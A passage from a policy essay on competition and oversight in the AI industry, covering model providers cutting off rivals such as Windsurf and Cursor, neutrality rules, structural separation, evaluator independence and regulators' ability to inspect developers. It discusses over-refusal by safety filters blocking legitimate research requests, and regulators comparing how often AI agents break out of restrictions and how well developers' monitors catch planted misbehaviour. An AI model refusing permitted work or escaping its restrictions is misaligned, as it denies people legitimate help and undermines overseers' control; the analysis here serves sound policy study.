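No neutrality bill seems to have followed. In May 2026, *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) still called on Congress and the states to act, and noted that the European Commission had decided not to extend its Digital Markets Act to generative AI. Eleven other AI bills had cleared House committees by September, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A Senate draft would do nearly the opposite of a neutrality bill, letting the federal government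 block unsafe models and overriding state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

### Windsurf and Cursor

Windsurf sold a coding agent that relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude models. By April 2025 it had annualised revenue of $100 million, and OpenAI was negotiating to buy it for about $3 billion. The press reported on 5 May that the two companies had reached a deal. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf under five days' notice that it would cut off direct access to Claude.

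Anthropic's spokesperson said the company was prioritizing "sustainable partnerships" because its capacity was limited. Two days after the notice, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told a conference that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also had its own coding agent, Claude Code. Some frustrated users left Windsurf for competitors. OpenAI's purchase fell through, Google paid $2.4 billion for key staff and technology, and the AI company Cognition bought the rest. Windsurf later offered more than 20 models, and its default model was based on Claude.

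Cursor, a larger coding tool and an Anthropic customer, has been part of two disputes. In January 2026, Anthropic stopped staff at one of Cursor's own customers, Elon Musk's AI company xAI, from using Claude through Cursor. An xAI co-founder told the staff that Anthropic was applying a new policy to its major competitors, according to Storyboard18's *Anthropic blocks xAI from using Claude deepening rivalry in the AI race*.

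SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide future models, including its next, Astra. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would obey its terms, citing a broken contract at Twitter after Musk bought it and Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

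Anthropic instead promised Cursor more computing power for Claude. State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026) points out that Anthropic was renting computing power from SpaceX at the time. The cutoff did limited damage because OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, according to the company's chief executive.

Current law gives application companies little protection. American antitrust law rarely forces even a monopolist to deal with a competitor, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026). Europe's cloud rules help customers who want to leave a provider, but not those whose provider drops them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026).

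### A rival developer

If Congress passed the neutrality rule with a corrected exception that let providers refuse service to prevent serious harm, the FTC would hear complaints and courts would review its decisions.

Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. That is probably right if Kaplan gave the real reason, though Anthropic could argue that a company about to join OpenAI is not "similarly situated" to an independent startup. The statute should settle this point explicitly, because most disputes between competitors would otherwise depend on what that phrase means. The shortage of computing power is a better excuse in principle, since even an innkeeper could turn people away when the inn was full. But Anthropic would have to show that it applied the same rationing rule to other customers and to Claude Code.

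A ban on distillation is easier to defend if it covers every customer. Such a ban stops competitors from training their own models on the provider's answers but still lets them build applications. It may also have a safety purpose, because distillation could pass dangerous abilities to a developer with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's terms go much further and forbid customers to build any competing "product or service", according to Brookings. A neutrality rule would probably prohibit that broader restriction.

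OpenAI's case against Cursor is more evenly balanced. A carrier can refuse a customer who has broken reasonable rules, but Cursor's new owner had committed the earlier violations through other companies. The FTC could ask whether audits or a financial penalty would have been enough. Developers could still use their own OpenAI accounts inside Cursor, which suggests OpenAI did not consider the tool itself dangerous. In OpenAI's defence, those developers had accepted its terms directly, so OpenAI could hold them responsible.

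The case for withholding Astra was stronger than the case for withdrawing older models. State of AI reports that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" cybersecurity level in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI could reasonably want more assurance about who was using such a model.

The speed of a ruling would matter as much as its outcome. A startup with five days' notice can't wait two years, so the FTC would need power to order continued service during its investigation, unless the provider could show an immediate danger.

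A duty to serve rivals could even help with safety, because it would keep a provider from excluding competitors who are well qualified to find its model's faults. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access in August 2025, OpenAI had been comparing Claude with its own models on safety as well as on coding and writing.

### A dangerous biology request

An exception to common carriage that let model providers refuse only "illegal activity" would be too narrow. Asking a model how to make a virus spread more easily may be legal, and the customer may be a vaccine researcher, so the exception might not let the provider refuse.

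If the model refuses this request from everyone, the provider is treating its customers alike, as a carrier does when it won't accept explosives from anybody. But some people have a good reason to ask, which is a harder problem. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and how Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to provide suitable access.

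Special access requires identity checks, which an innkeeper could not demand under *Rex v. Ivens*. Banks already have to verify their customers, so a statute could allow these checks and still require equal treatment. The provider would publish its criteria and apply them consistently. If it approved a drug company's laboratory but rejected a university laboratory with the same training and security, the university could complain.

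Regulators would have to judge a provider's refusal policy as a whole, not each refusal. Suppose a provider receives a million legitimate biology requests a day and ten malicious ones. If its filter blocks 90% of the malicious requests and 1% of the legitimate ones, it stops nine malicious requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones. An agency couldn't hear 10,000 complaints a day, but it could check whether the filter worked, whether a more accurate one was available and whether wrongly refused researchers could appeal quickly. The FTC has few biologists, so it would need advice from a scientific agency.

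Staged release creates a similar difficulty. Ramzanali and Rajan's draft covers differences in "version availability", so a developer that first released a model in its own application might violate it. The developer may have a good reason to start there, because it can watch for problems more closely. A safety exception could allow a release that starts there if the developer also admitted outside applications with equivalent monitoring.

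A full duty to serve would cause more trouble than a ban on discrimination. In June 2026, Anthropic paused two new models for every user after the White House barred foreign nationals from using them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). A ban on discrimination would allow that pause, because Anthropic treated all users alike. A telephone-style duty to serve might require a company to get permission before withdrawing a model, which would be dangerous if the company had just found that the model was helping people build weapons.

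### A lawful but disfavoured speaker

A legal political group whose views most people find offensive might want to use a model to sort its mail and write leaflets.

Suppose a group wants to use a model to sort its mail and write leaflets. A neutrality rule would require the provider to sell the group an account on the usual terms, since sorting mail is no more dangerous for one group than for another. The rule is harder to apply to the leaflets. The model could refuse to write insults about a religion if it refused everyone. But if it wrote leaflets for only one side of a lawful debate, a group on the other side could plausibly claim discrimination, and the provider could plausibly claim that the government would be controlling its speech by enforcing the rule.

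*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) is the most important recent case on this conflict. Florida and Texas had passed laws that limited how large social media companies could remove or demote users' posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. The majority also said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts for a feed, and that a state may not interfere just to create what it considers a better balance of views. It left open whether this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether a company still makes an expressive choice if it leaves moderation to an AI system.

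A developer could use *Moody* to argue that training a model to take a certain tone or decline certain subjects is an expressive choice. It could also cite *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), because a model that writes a leaflet is more like a website designer than a telephone line. The Court held in that case that Colorado could not force a website designer to create wedding sites that conflicted with her beliefs.

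The free-speech argument is much weaker against rules about ordinary access. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court upheld a law that denied federal money to universities unless they gave military recruiters the same access as other employers, reasoning that hosting recruiters did not mean agreeing with them. A federal appeals court also rejected a free-speech challenge to net neutrality in 2016, because internet providers were passing on other people's messages. A rule about accounts, prices and speed would therefore have a good chance of surviving a similar challenge, but a rule that dictated what a model writes probably would not.

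A court would be a better judge of these refusals than an agency. Agency officials who could decide which political refusals were reasonable might use that power to help their allies.

### A government agency that rejects usage limits

The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is a real example. The department had used a special version of Claude since March 2025. The contract terms were looser than those for commercial customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and could not see how the department used the model.

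In autumn 2025 the department asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not anticipate surveillance with AI. It also offered to help the department move to another supplier. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

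Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth applied the label and barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. Anthropic challenged these actions in two courts, under different statutes:

- In August, the federal district court in California ruled mostly for Anthropic. It found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its criticism and had denied it a fair process. It also said the department was free to choose another supplier.
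- In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under another procurement law, with one judge dissenting. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and that the case was still open in November.

Neither ruling settles whether the government could have forced Anthropic to sell Claude without the limits, because Hegseth used the label instead.

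A neutrality rule would probably have favoured Anthropic, because the department faced no worse terms than similar customers, and a provider doesn't discriminate if it bans all its customers from using its model for autonomous killing. The department would have done better under a strict duty to carry all lawful traffic. A telephone company can't refuse to connect a general's call because it objects to a military operation, and "all lawful uses" is essentially the same rule applied to a model.

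People who think elected governments should decide how to use military technology may prefer the strict rule. Hegseth told Anthropic that its competitors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. But the strict rule would remove a check on the government just when a developer had evidence that its model was unsuitable for the task. It would also make safety depend on whether the law had been updated to cover the technology.

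Choosing a judge is especially hard when the executive branch is the customer. If the president could dismiss the head of the agency that enforced the rule, the executive branch would also be judging its supplier's excuse. These cases should go straight to a court that can examine classified evidence.

### When safety is an excuse

For decades, AT&T excluded competitors by banning customers from attaching other companies' equipment to its telephones, supposedly to protect the network. The ban even covered the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep conversations private. A court rejected that restriction in 1956, and in 1968 the FCC struck down the general ban after AT&T tried to exclude the Carterfone, which connected telephones to two-way radios. AT&T then required customers who attached other companies' equipment to rent a protective device from it. In the 1970s, the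 FCC replaced this requirement with technical standards that any manufacturer could meet.

AI providers face a similar temptation. IDC (2026), a market research firm, notes that OpenAI's decision on Cursor strengthened its own coding product, Codex, by removing a leading alternative. IDC also treats distillation as a serious commercial risk, so a provider can have a competitive motive and a genuine concern at the same time. A regulator will nearly always find evidence of a commercial motive, so that evidence can't settle the matter.

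Comparing the possible losses doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a refusal would destroy a startup worth $3 billion, while misuse of the model could cause $1 trillion of damage. Refusal is justified on cost alone if serving the startup has more than a 0.3% chance of causing that damage. If the worst plausible damage is $6 billion, the chance has to exceed 50%. A provider could therefore justify almost any refusal by describing a large enough catastrophe, unless it had to show evidence that its model could cause one and that serving the customer would make it more likely.

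The FCC's solution to the telephone problem would work fairly well for AI models. A standard could specify the monitoring, identity checks and security that an application needs before it can use a dangerous model, and an independent tester could certify companies that meet it. The provider's own applications would have to pass too. Standards would need frequent updates, and in the first weeks after a model's release, the developer may be the only one who knows enough to write one. During that period, it would be reasonable for the provider to refuse access until a fixed date.

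Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) argues that open access has to come before safety oversight, because nobody can audit a system they cannot test. Auditors do need access, but a law can give it to them without giving it to every customer.

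## Structural separation in the AI stack

A neutrality rule requires an AI provider to treat its competitors fairly, but the provider would still gain from slightly slowing a rival's service, and an outsider might never notice. Structural separation removes that motive by barring the provider from owning a business that competes with those rivals.

### Why a supplier might hold back its rivals

Suppose a cloud company rents computing power to an independent AI developer and also sells a model of its own. It earns $4 on the computing behind each of the developer's customers, and would earn $10 if that customer used its own model instead. If it slows the developer's service, it loses $4 on every customer who leaves and gains $10 on every one who switches to its model. The slowdown is profitable if more than 40% of those who leave switch to its model. A cloud company without its own model would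 only lose money by slowing the service.

Price control can strengthen the motive. If a regulator cut the profit on computing to $1, the slowdown would be profitable even if only a little over 10% of the departing customers switched. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) suggests that tight regulation of local telephone prices may have given AT&T a similar reason to exclude competitors from less regulated markets. A government that capped the price of computing or model access would therefore have a stronger case for separation.

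Narechania and Sitaraman prefer separation to neutrality rules mainly because separation is easier to enforce. Under a neutrality rule, the regulator has to audit prices and service, or wait for complaints from companies that may be afraid to anger their supplier. Under separation, it mostly needs to know who owns what. But a separated company can still favour some customers over others, so Narechania and Sitaraman would often use both remedies.

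### Railroads and banks

In the early 1900s, several American railroads owned the mines whose coal they carried. The commodities clause of the Hepburn Act of 1906 barred railroads from carrying goods they produced or had an interest in, except timber. Ramzanali's *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* compares the layers of the AI stack to coal, railroads, plants and manufacturing.

The clause achieved little at first. A ban on ownership is easy to enforce only if the law says what counts as ownership, and in 1909 the Supreme Court ruled that a railroad could still carry coal from a mining company in which it owned shares, as long as the two were genuinely separate companies. Railroads therefore kept their mines through subsidiaries, or through coal companies with the same shareholders. The Court gradually became stricter, and in 1920, 14 years after Congress passed the clause, it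 ordered the Reading system to separate its railroads from its coal business.

Banking law had similar gaps. The Banking Act of 1933 barred banks from affiliating with firms that mainly dealt in securities, and the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 made companies with two or more banks give up most of their other businesses. Transamerica, which owned banks and insurers, spun off its banks. But the 1956 law exempted companies with only one bank, and many of the largest banks reorganised to use the exemption before Congress closed it in 1970. Regulators began to loosen the separation between banking and securities in the 1980s, and Congress repealed most of it in 1999. The separation between banking and ordinary commerce has largely survived.

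One justification for the 1933 law was that banks had sold the public bad securities so that struggling borrowers could repay their bank loans. In 1994, Randall Kroszner and Raghuram Rajan tested this by comparing securities underwritten by banks' affiliates in the 1920s with similar ones underwritten by independent investment banks. The affiliates' securities defaulted less often. Investors apparently knew about the conflict of interest and were wary of the riskier issues, so the banks had to sell safer ones. A conflict of interest is therefore not enough to show that separating a company's businesses would help customers.

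### The two AT&T decrees

AT&T's Bell System ran most of the American telephone network and bought nearly all its equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric. The government sued in 1949 to separate the two companies, but the Defense Department lobbied against a breakup, and the 1956 settlement let AT&T keep Western Electric. The settlement instead required AT&T to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge and stay out of other industries.

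Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured the effect by counting how often other companies' new patents cited Bell's. These citations rose by 17% over five years, with increases of 32% for start-ups and individual inventors and about 6% for large, old companies. None of the increase came from telecommunications equipment, the market the lawsuit was about. Competing equipment makers could now use Bell's technology, but Bell's local telephone companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones.

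The government sued AT&T again in 1974. Under a decree agreed in January 1982, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent "Baby Bells" two years later. The Baby Bells had to give every long-distance company equal access to their networks, and they could not manufacture equipment. Western Electric's share of their equipment purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986.

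To study innovation after the breakup, Watzinger and Schnitzer compared 232 narrow fields of technology in which Bell had been active with similar fields in which it had not. Patenting followed nearly the same path in both sets until 1982. Over the next eight years, it grew by 19% more in Bell's fields, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 31%. That was about 1,065 extra patents a year, or 2.6% of all American patents.

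Many people had feared that the breakup would harm Bell Labs, which had invented the transistor. Watzinger and Schnitzer used a weighted average of IBM, Kodak and General Electric to estimate Bell's patenting without the breakup. Compared with that estimate, Bell and its successors filed 24% fewer patents a year but more of the heavily cited ones. Other companies more than made up the difference and tried a wider range of technical approaches. About 63% of the overall increase in patents came from companies that already held patents, so many of Bell's competitors had been ready to expand.

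The two decrees are only weak evidence that licensing fails and separation works, because they were 26 years apart and the second combined separation with an equal-access rule. Patents are also a rough measure of innovation, though spending on research rose too. Watzinger and Schnitzer checked several other explanations for the increase in patenting, which was still 16% when they left out software and data patents, which other legal changes had affected. They found a similar increase of about 15% in oil-related patents after the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911. These results are encouraging, but they cover only two breakups.

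*When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2023) says the lesson applies if a company controls a facility its competitors can't do without and those competitors are ready to enter. AI clearly has companies ready to enter. The other condition is more doubtful, because a household in 1980 had one local telephone company, while an AI developer can rent from several clouds. The studies also don't address safety. Someone who wants AI to develop more slowly might see a 19% increase in innovation as a drawback.

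### Who owns and supplies whom

Four companies show how far the layers of the AI industry now overlap:

| Company | Chips | Models | Applications | Ties to other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU | Gemini | Search, office software | Owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing |
| Amazon | Trainium | Nova | Shopping assistant | Owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing |
| Microsoft | Maia | MAI | Office software, GitHub Copilot | Owns part of OpenAI; sells computing to OpenAI and Anthropic |
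| SpaceX | Buys Nvidia's | Grok | Cursor | Rents computing to Anthropic |

The most detailed public account of such ties is the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), which draws on internal documents up to September 2024. By the end of 2024, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic. Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, which had promised to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud.

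The cloud companies also learned a great deal about their partners. At least one saw its partner's weekly revenue trends, and at least one planned to train its own models on output from its partner's models. One described its partnerships as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. The FTC staff did not assess whether any of this was illegal.

The sums have since become much larger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Amazon has invested $18 billion in Anthropic, which has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036. The cloud companies' marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing.

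Chip makers have become investors too. In late 2025 Nvidia agreed to put up to $10 billion into Anthropic, and AMD offered OpenAI the right to buy about 10% of AMD for almost nothing if OpenAI bought enough AMD chips. Broadcom has become a lender, financing Anthropic's chip rent through $42 billion of notes. Anthropic owes 9% interest on the notes, which compounds instead of being paid in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

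After Anthropic's share offering, Amazon will own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, generally without voting rights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Even a non-voting stake affects a cloud company's incentives. Suppose the cloud company in the earlier example owned 15% of the developer, and the developer earned $6 on each customer. Each customer who left the developer would cost the cloud company another 90 cents, so a slowdown would pay only if at least 49% of the departing customers switched to the cloud company's model. The cloud company would treat that developer slightly better, but it would have a new reason to disadvantage the developer's competitors.

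### Separating the cloud from models

*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) proposes a federal law that would bar companies that rent out computing power from also owning the AI models, applications or other software that depend on it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which together have about two-thirds of the cloud market, would have to divest one side or the other. The separated companies could not share staff or board members. The law would apply to companies of any size, so it might also affect SpaceX.

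The proposal exempts companies that use their data centres only for themselves, as Meta did when Ramzanali wrote. This keeps the law simple, but it would let Google keep both Gemini and its data centres if it stopped renting the data centres to others. Anthropic would then lose one of its main suppliers. Regulators could require a company to keep serving existing customers for several years, but they couldn't easily make it build new capacity for its competitors.

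Separation could also make computing more expensive. Engineers who design a chip, a model and the serving software together can adapt each to the others. If computing had cost Anthropic 10% more in the first half of 2026, the company would have paid about $890 million extra, or 5.5% of its revenue. Separate companies can do some of this joint design by contract, as Anthropic does when it helps Amazon develop Trainium chips. But Amazon owned part of Anthropic during that work, so their collaboration is weak evidence of how well unconnected companies would cooperate.

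Ramzanali's proposal would let a cloud company keep its chips, which matters because integration has brought competition to Nvidia. Google's own demand made it worthwhile to develop TPUs before it had any outside customers. A rule that separated every layer would have prevented this. Even under Ramzanali's version, a cloud company without a model would have to persuade outside developers to use its next chip. The proposal would also stop cloud companies from entering the model market, though they are among the few companies that could afford to enter it.

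The effect on funding depends on when separation happens. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and has $131 billion left, so it could probably manage without new money from Amazon or Google. A younger developer would have more trouble replacing cloud companies as investors, because they can offer computing as well as cash and can resell the capacity if the developer fails. A law could allow small stakes that carry no votes or access to confidential information, but the railroads' experience suggests that companies would structure their deals to qualify for any such exception.

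Ramzanali argues that shareholders might gain from a breakup, because investors often value a conglomerate at less than the sum of its parts. The companies could have split voluntarily for years but have not, which suggests their managers see more value or more power in staying together.

A separated cloud company could help with oversight. It knows how much computing a developer uses, and Ramzanali would also require it to verify its customers' identities. If it owned no part of the developer, it would have less reason to overlook a suspicious training run. But it would still have a financial reason not to report a customer that has promised to spend $110 billion.

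There is a case for this separation, but it is weaker than it was for AT&T. A less drastic step would be to ban cloud companies from giving their model teams confidential information about rival developers. Britain did something similar in 2006, when BT placed its local network in a separately managed division, Openreach, but still owned it. Regulators demanded a stronger separation a decade later because they thought BT still had too much influence over Openreach's decisions.

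### Separating models from applications

The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists as one option a ban on model developers operating in other AI markets. Such a rule would have removed Anthropic's motive to favour its own coding agent over Windsurf. It would also force OpenAI to sell ChatGPT, and the new owner could choose among all the available models. Few other measures would help a new model developer find customers as much.

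But it is hard to say where a model ends and an application begins. Developers now train models to search the web, run code and operate other software, tasks that applications used to handle. The FCC had the same trouble when it tried to separate basic telephone service from data processing, and it rewrote its rules twice between 1971 and 1986. A developer without an application would also see less of how people use and misuse its models.

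Ramzanali wants to break up the cloud companies but takes a milder approach to model providers. The neutrality rule that Ramzanali and Wheeler support would let those providers keep their applications. That seems better than breaking them up, because a legal definition of a model could be out of date before a court had interpreted it, whereas computing power is a fairly standard product with a recognisable boundary.

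### Separating developers from evaluators

A different kind of separation would divide the people who build a model from those who judge whether it is safe. The developer loses money if a test delays a release, so it has a reason to choose easy tests or interpret the results generously. An outside evaluator has a similar incentive if it depends on the developer for income.

US law partly separated auditing from consulting after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling their audit clients bookkeeping, valuations, the design of financial systems and several other services. The lead partner on an audit must change every five years, and a public board inspects the audit firms. Companies still pay their own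 auditors, although a committee of independent directors now chooses them.

AI already has comparable conflicts:

- OpenAI paid the research group Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing models, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI did not disclose this until after OpenAI had announced an impressive score on the test.
- Scale AI sold training data to several leading developers and also ranked their models. In 2025 Meta, which competes with them, bought 49% of the company.

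Neither case shows that anyone falsified a result, but both give outsiders a reason to doubt one.

A rule modelled on Sarbanes-Oxley would stop an evaluator from selling training data, practice environments or safety consulting to a developer whose models it assesses. The evaluator's staff could not own shares in the developer and would have to wait before taking a job there. Developers would still test their own models, just as companies keep their own accounts. Developers need to find problems during training, and they usually know their models best.

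It is unclear how much the ban on consulting improved audits. One well-known 2002 study found that companies that paid their auditors more for other services were more likely to manipulate their reported earnings. But another well-known study from that year found that auditors who were paid more for other services were no less willing to warn that a client might fail.

The evidence for changing who pays auditors is stronger. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the experimenters assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely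 to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experimenters made these changes together, the results can't isolate the effect of payment.

AI evaluation could use the same design. A 0.1% levy on Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue, at their third-quarter rates, would raise about $108 million a year. A public body could use the money to assign evaluators to developers and repeat some of their tests. Developers could then no longer drop an evaluator for finding too much, as they can now with the embedded evaluators they invite in.

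The main difficulty is a shortage of qualified people. Many of those who understand frontier models have worked for a developer, own shares in one or hope to be hired by one, so strict rules could leave too few evaluators. Accounting already has this problem. Arthur Andersen's collapse left four large audit firms, and a multinational that uses one for its audit and two for consulting may have only one realistic alternative auditor. An AI regulator could start with the central fund and the ban on share ownership, which exclude fewer people than a long ban on moving between developers and evaluators.

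## Whether fewer developers are easier to oversee

Qualified evaluators are scarce, so they could cover a few AI developers much more thoroughly than many. Some people therefore see a concentrated industry as an opportunity for external oversight. Others expect the few remaining companies to become too powerful for anyone to oversee.

### Few sites, but few sources

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, recently studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The study took about fifteen interviews and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At that rate, a regulator that investigated ten such questions a year at each developer would need about 30 full-time investigators for five developers and about 150 for 25. The cost would be trivial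 next to the industry's revenue, but the regulator might be unable to hire 150 suitable people.

Inspectors with only a few companies to watch can get to know each one well, including which managers cut corners and which records are reliable. Large developers can also afford to pay for the inspections, much as American nuclear operators cover most of their regulator's budget through fees. And if every major developer needs a licence, a regulator can put pressure on most of the industry by threatening to withdraw a few licences.

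A regulator's threat to suspend a model is weaker if customers have nowhere else to go. Suppose an unsafe model is likely to cause $5 billion of harm while its developer fixes it. If customers can switch to another developer, suspending the model might cost them $1 billion, and the regulator should suspend it. If no other developer exists, the suspension might cost $20 billion. The regulator would probably leave the model running, and the developer would know this in advance.

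A regulator also has trouble getting independent information about a dominant company. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that governments know little about how AI companies build their models beyond what the companies volunteer. Competitors can partly fill this gap, because they understand the technology and have a commercial reason to report each other's failings.

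Boeing, the only American maker of large passenger jets, shows both difficulties. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying its aircraft. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the flight-control software involved. The FAA grounded the plane for 20 months, which airlines could survive because they had other aircraft. When a panel blew off another 737 MAX in January 2024, the FAA grounded similar planes for a few weeks and limited Boeing's production but didn't halt it.

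Employees are another source of information, and they take a large risk when they speak. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees had exposed about 17% of them. Of the employees whose names were public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. An AI safety researcher who loses a job today can apply to several other frontier developers, but might have to leave the field if only one developer were left.

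### Yardstick competition

A regulator can learn a lot about one company by comparing it with similar ones. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985), the economist Andrei Shleifer used such comparisons to solve a problem in rate regulation. A monopolist whose prices are based on its own costs has little reason to reduce those costs, and the regulator usually can't tell how low they could go.

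Shleifer imagined n identical monopolists that each serve a separate area. The regulator sets firm i's price at the average cost per unit of all the others:

p_i = (sum of c_j for every firm j except i) / (n − 1).

The regulator also pays each firm the average amount the others spent on reducing their costs. A firm's own costs don't affect its price, so it keeps everything it saves. In Shleifer's model, every firm then chooses the efficient level of cost and breaks even.

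For example, suppose three firms have a cost of 10 per unit and a fourth has a cost of 13. The fourth may charge only 10, the average of the other three firms' costs, so it loses 3 per unit until it lowers its own. Each of the others may charge 11, the average of 10, 10 and 13, and earns 1 per unit. If the fourth firm cuts its cost to 10, every price falls to 10.

A merger leaves the regulator with one fewer independent company to compare. It can also let the merged company influence its own price, because high costs in one of its areas raise the price it may charge in another. Britain therefore introduced special reviews of large water mergers when it privatised the water companies of England and Wales in 1989. In 1996 the government blocked two competing bids for South West Water, partly to preserve the regulator's comparisons.

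The first few mergers do the least to weaken a regulator's comparisons between firms. If each firm's cost varies independently with variance σ², the difference between one firm's cost and the average of the others has variance σ²n/(n − 1), where n is the number of firms. That is 1.11σ² with ten firms, 1.25σ² with five and 2σ² with two. With two firms, the regulator can see that their costs differ but can't tell which firm is unusual, and with one it has no other firm to compare.

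Shleifer wrote about costs, so applying his argument to safety is an inference, but nuclear regulators already compare reactors' safety in a similar way. Since 2000, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has given extra attention to any reactor with more than three unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, a threshold it based on the normal range across the industry.

An AI regulator could likewise compare how often developers' agents break out of their restrictions, how quickly the developers respond and what share of their computing they use for safety tests. It would have to interpret incident reports carefully, because a developer that looks harder for problems will find more of them. Suppose two developers each report nine incidents in the same amount of agent work, but when the regulator plants examples of misbehaviour, one developer's monitors catch 90% of them and the other's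 catch 45%. The first developer probably had about ten incidents and the second about 20. If the regulator punished developers for reporting more incidents, it would favour those with worse monitors.

METR has started making such comparisons. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR applied the same process to the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Comparison also helped in its later study of Anthropic. Using Anthropic's version of a capability index, METR estimated that the company's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's two possible explanations are that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress and that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than others do. METR would have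 had no reason to question the higher figure without other developers to compare.

### Commissions, resident examiners and peer review

Existing industries organise inspection in several ways. The table separates the two parts of American nuclear oversight, the NRC and the industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

| | Utility commission | Bank examiners | NRC | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
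| Who inspects | Commission staff, with questions from customer groups | Government teams assigned to the largest banks | Government inspectors based at each plant | Visiting teams that include other operators' staff |
| How often | Mainly when a company wants to change its prices | All year | All year | About every two years |
| What the public sees | Most of the evidence and the decision | Very little before a formal order | Most findings | Very little |
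| Strongest sanction | Refuse a price or the recovery of a cost | Remove managers or close the bank | Shut down the reactor | A poor grade, which affects insurance and reputation |

A utility commission works like a court. The company files its case, and commission staff, consumer advocates and large customers can all demand documents. Witnesses testify under oath, and opponents cross-examine them. This procedure is good at exposing weak arguments because several parties are paid to look for them, and it could do the same for a developer's claim that a model is safe. But a case typically takes many months, which is too slow for an incident involving a model already in use.

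Bank examiners can follow events as they happen. They read internal reports, question staff and grade each bank from 1 to 5 on areas such as capital, management and access to cash. If a bank doesn't fix problems after private criticism, they can issue formal orders.

Even with good access, supervisors must still be willing to confront a company. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory criticisms, about three times the average for similar banks. That comparison should have been a warning, but the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough.

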